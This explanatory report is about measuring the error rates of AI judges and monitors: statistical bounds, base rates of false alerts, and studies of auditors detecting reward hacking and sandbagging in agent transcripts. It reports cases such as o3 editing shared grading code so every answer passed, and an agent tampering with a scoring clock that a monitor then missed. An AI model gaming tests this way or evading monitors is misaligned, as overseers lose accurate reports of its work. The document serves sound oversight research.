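Some questions have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether an account locks after five wrong passwords. For other work, the answer comes later, in a bug report or a customer's complaint. For some decisions, it never comes. If a shop wrongly refuses to let a customer pay in instalments, that customer has no chance to show that they would have paid. To check its refusals, the shop would have to reassess a sample of refused applications from the original records.

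*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to use human labels to measure a judge's error rates. People label a set of items as correct or incorrect, the judge marks the same items, and the two sets of results are compared. Unless adjusted for these error rates, the share of work the judge passes is a biased estimate of the share that is correct, because it also reflects the judge's mistakes.

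These error rates may apply to only one executor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measures a judge's quality with Youden's *J*:

*J* = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one that decides at random has a *J* of 0. When Gemma 4 31B marked answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for those from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics, its *J* was almost the same for both, at 0.67 for Qwen and 0.64 for Gemma 3. Mistral Large, a judge from a different company, also did much worse on Gemma 3's biology answers than on Qwen's, so the judge and the answering model being from the same family can't be the whole explanation. Fiedler found that applying one set of error rates to both answering models could make the less accurate one look better.

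The shop should therefore test the judge on-policy, using work that the judge's own executor has just produced. It could take 200 recent changes and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. It would then run the judge on those changes with the same model, instructions and context that the pipeline uses. Running the judge again in a fresh context, and then with another model, would show how much the original context and model each contribute to the misses. The shop should repeat the trial whenever it changes the executor or the judge.

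### What a small test can establish

A check that catches every planted fault may still have a substantial miss rate. If the true miss rate is *m* and the faults are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to treat a miss rate as still possible until this chance falls below 5%. Solving for *m* gives:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Planted faults, none missed | Highest miss rate still possible |
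|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A reviewer that catches all 60 planted faults could still have a miss rate of about 5%. If all 60 are copies of one fault, the result is even weaker evidence, because a reviewer that recognises the first copy will probably recognise the rest.

When a check does miss some faults, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. For an observed rate *r* in *n* cases, the 95% range is:

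(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

This formula produces the range of 9% to 30% given earlier for Claude Code's classifier, which missed 17% of 52 actions. With ten times as many cases and the same miss rate, the range would be 14% to 21%. Anthropic explains that the sample is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label it. Harmless actions are plentiful, so the company measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 of them. That rate was 0.4%, with a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

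Even a large study can be weak evidence of how well a check catches faults if its cases contain few of them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked requests for court judgments against debtors, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant clearly raised their accuracy, by 5.3 percentage points. But the cases contained few real defects, and for some requirements the apparent change in the share of defects found depended on one or two cases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the assistant helped reviewers catch more defects.

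None of these ranges accounts for differences between the test and real use. If the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones, the true miss rate can be well above the top of the range.

### AI auditors on labelled transcripts

METR's investigators had to rely on AI to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) later tested how well models do this kind of work. The test covered reward hacking, which means cheating to get a good score, and sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to seem less dangerous.

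The transcripts came from MALT, a dataset that METR (2025) built from 21 models' attempts at software and research tasks. It has 10,919 transcripts, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. These include 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking. Nearly all the sandbagging was staged. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage its tasks or hold back, then had another model remove any mention of those instructions from Claude's reasoning.

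Hall and Thompson tested two of METR's original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to assess the logs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. A year earlier, METR's best monitors had caught 87% and 78% respectively, so newer models appear to have improved more on reward hacking than on sandbagging.

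In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had to write a system to solve a programming problem. It found that it shared some code with the grading program and changed that code so that every answer would pass. o3 wrote in its reasoning that this would give it a score of 100%.

The auditors missed some less clear-cut cases, but monitors can also miss obvious ones. In METR's earlier test, an agent had to make a piece of code run faster. It altered the clock that the scoring program used, so the code appeared to take a thousandth of the time. The agent described this as a "performance trick" in a code comment. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and stated that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR also found, by other means, a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had missed.

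The results for reward hacking are encouraging, although even a perfect score on 103 cases would be consistent with a miss rate of about 3%. The sandbagging figure is harder to interpret. METR warns that staged examples are often obvious, and that real sandbagging might look no different from the work of a weaker model. Its monitors also did worse on sandbagging when they couldn't read the agent's reasoning, which some companies don't make available.

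The auditors could have caught more if they had been allowed more false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off when they tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 labelled examples. METR chose a 5% false-alarm rate because that was about as many false alarms as its researchers could handle during an evaluation. A company with far more transcripts may not be able to handle the number of false alarms produced at that rate.

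### Why most alerts about rare faults are false

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions, and 200 of them (2%) contain serious misconduct. An auditor that detects 98% of the bad sessions raises 196 true alerts. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 good sessions, it raises 490 false alerts. Only 196 of the 686 alerts, or 29%, are real.

| Bad sessions | Detection rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Bad sessions missed |
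|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 5% | 196 | 490 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 5% | 10 | 500 | 0 |
| 2% | 83% | 0.4% | 166 | 39 | 34 |

The second row has the same auditor, but misconduct is rarer, and only about one alert in 50 is real. The last row uses the error rates of Claude Code's classifier, although those apply to single actions, not whole sessions. Most of this auditor's alerts are real, but it misses 34 bad sessions instead of 4.

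Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, but not yet feasible where a company has to catch nearly every case. An estimate can allow for false alarms without anyone knowing which alerts are false. If the auditor flags a share *f* of sessions and has a miss rate *m* and a false alarm rate *a*, the true share of bad sessions is:

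(*f* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *a*)

In the example, *f* is 6.86%, and the formula gives (6.86 − 5) ÷ (98 − 5), or 2%. But when misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can distort this estimate. If the rate is really 6%, the auditor flags 7.84% of sessions, and a company that still assumes 5% will estimate that 3.1% of sessions are bad. The formula also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because its denominator, Youden's *J*, is then close to zero.

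The company can avoid relying on the false alarm rate by having people examine a random 100 of the 686 alerts. If they find 29 real cases, the company can estimate that between about 1.5% and 2.7% of all sessions were bad, assuming the reviewers are right and the auditor detects 98%. That estimate is accurate enough to show whether misconduct has doubled since last year. Zhang likewise wanted to track whether misbehaviour in real coding sessions was rising or falling.

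But a company that wants to stop every bad session has to examine all 686 alerts. At 15 minutes each, this takes one person more than four working weeks, and about 120 of those roughly 170 hours are spent on false alarms. If another 10,000 sessions arrive every week, the queue keeps growing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to the alert, from the alert to the review, and from the review to the repair. If an auditor flags a stolen password within a minute but nobody reads the alert for three weeks, the thief has those three weeks to use the password.
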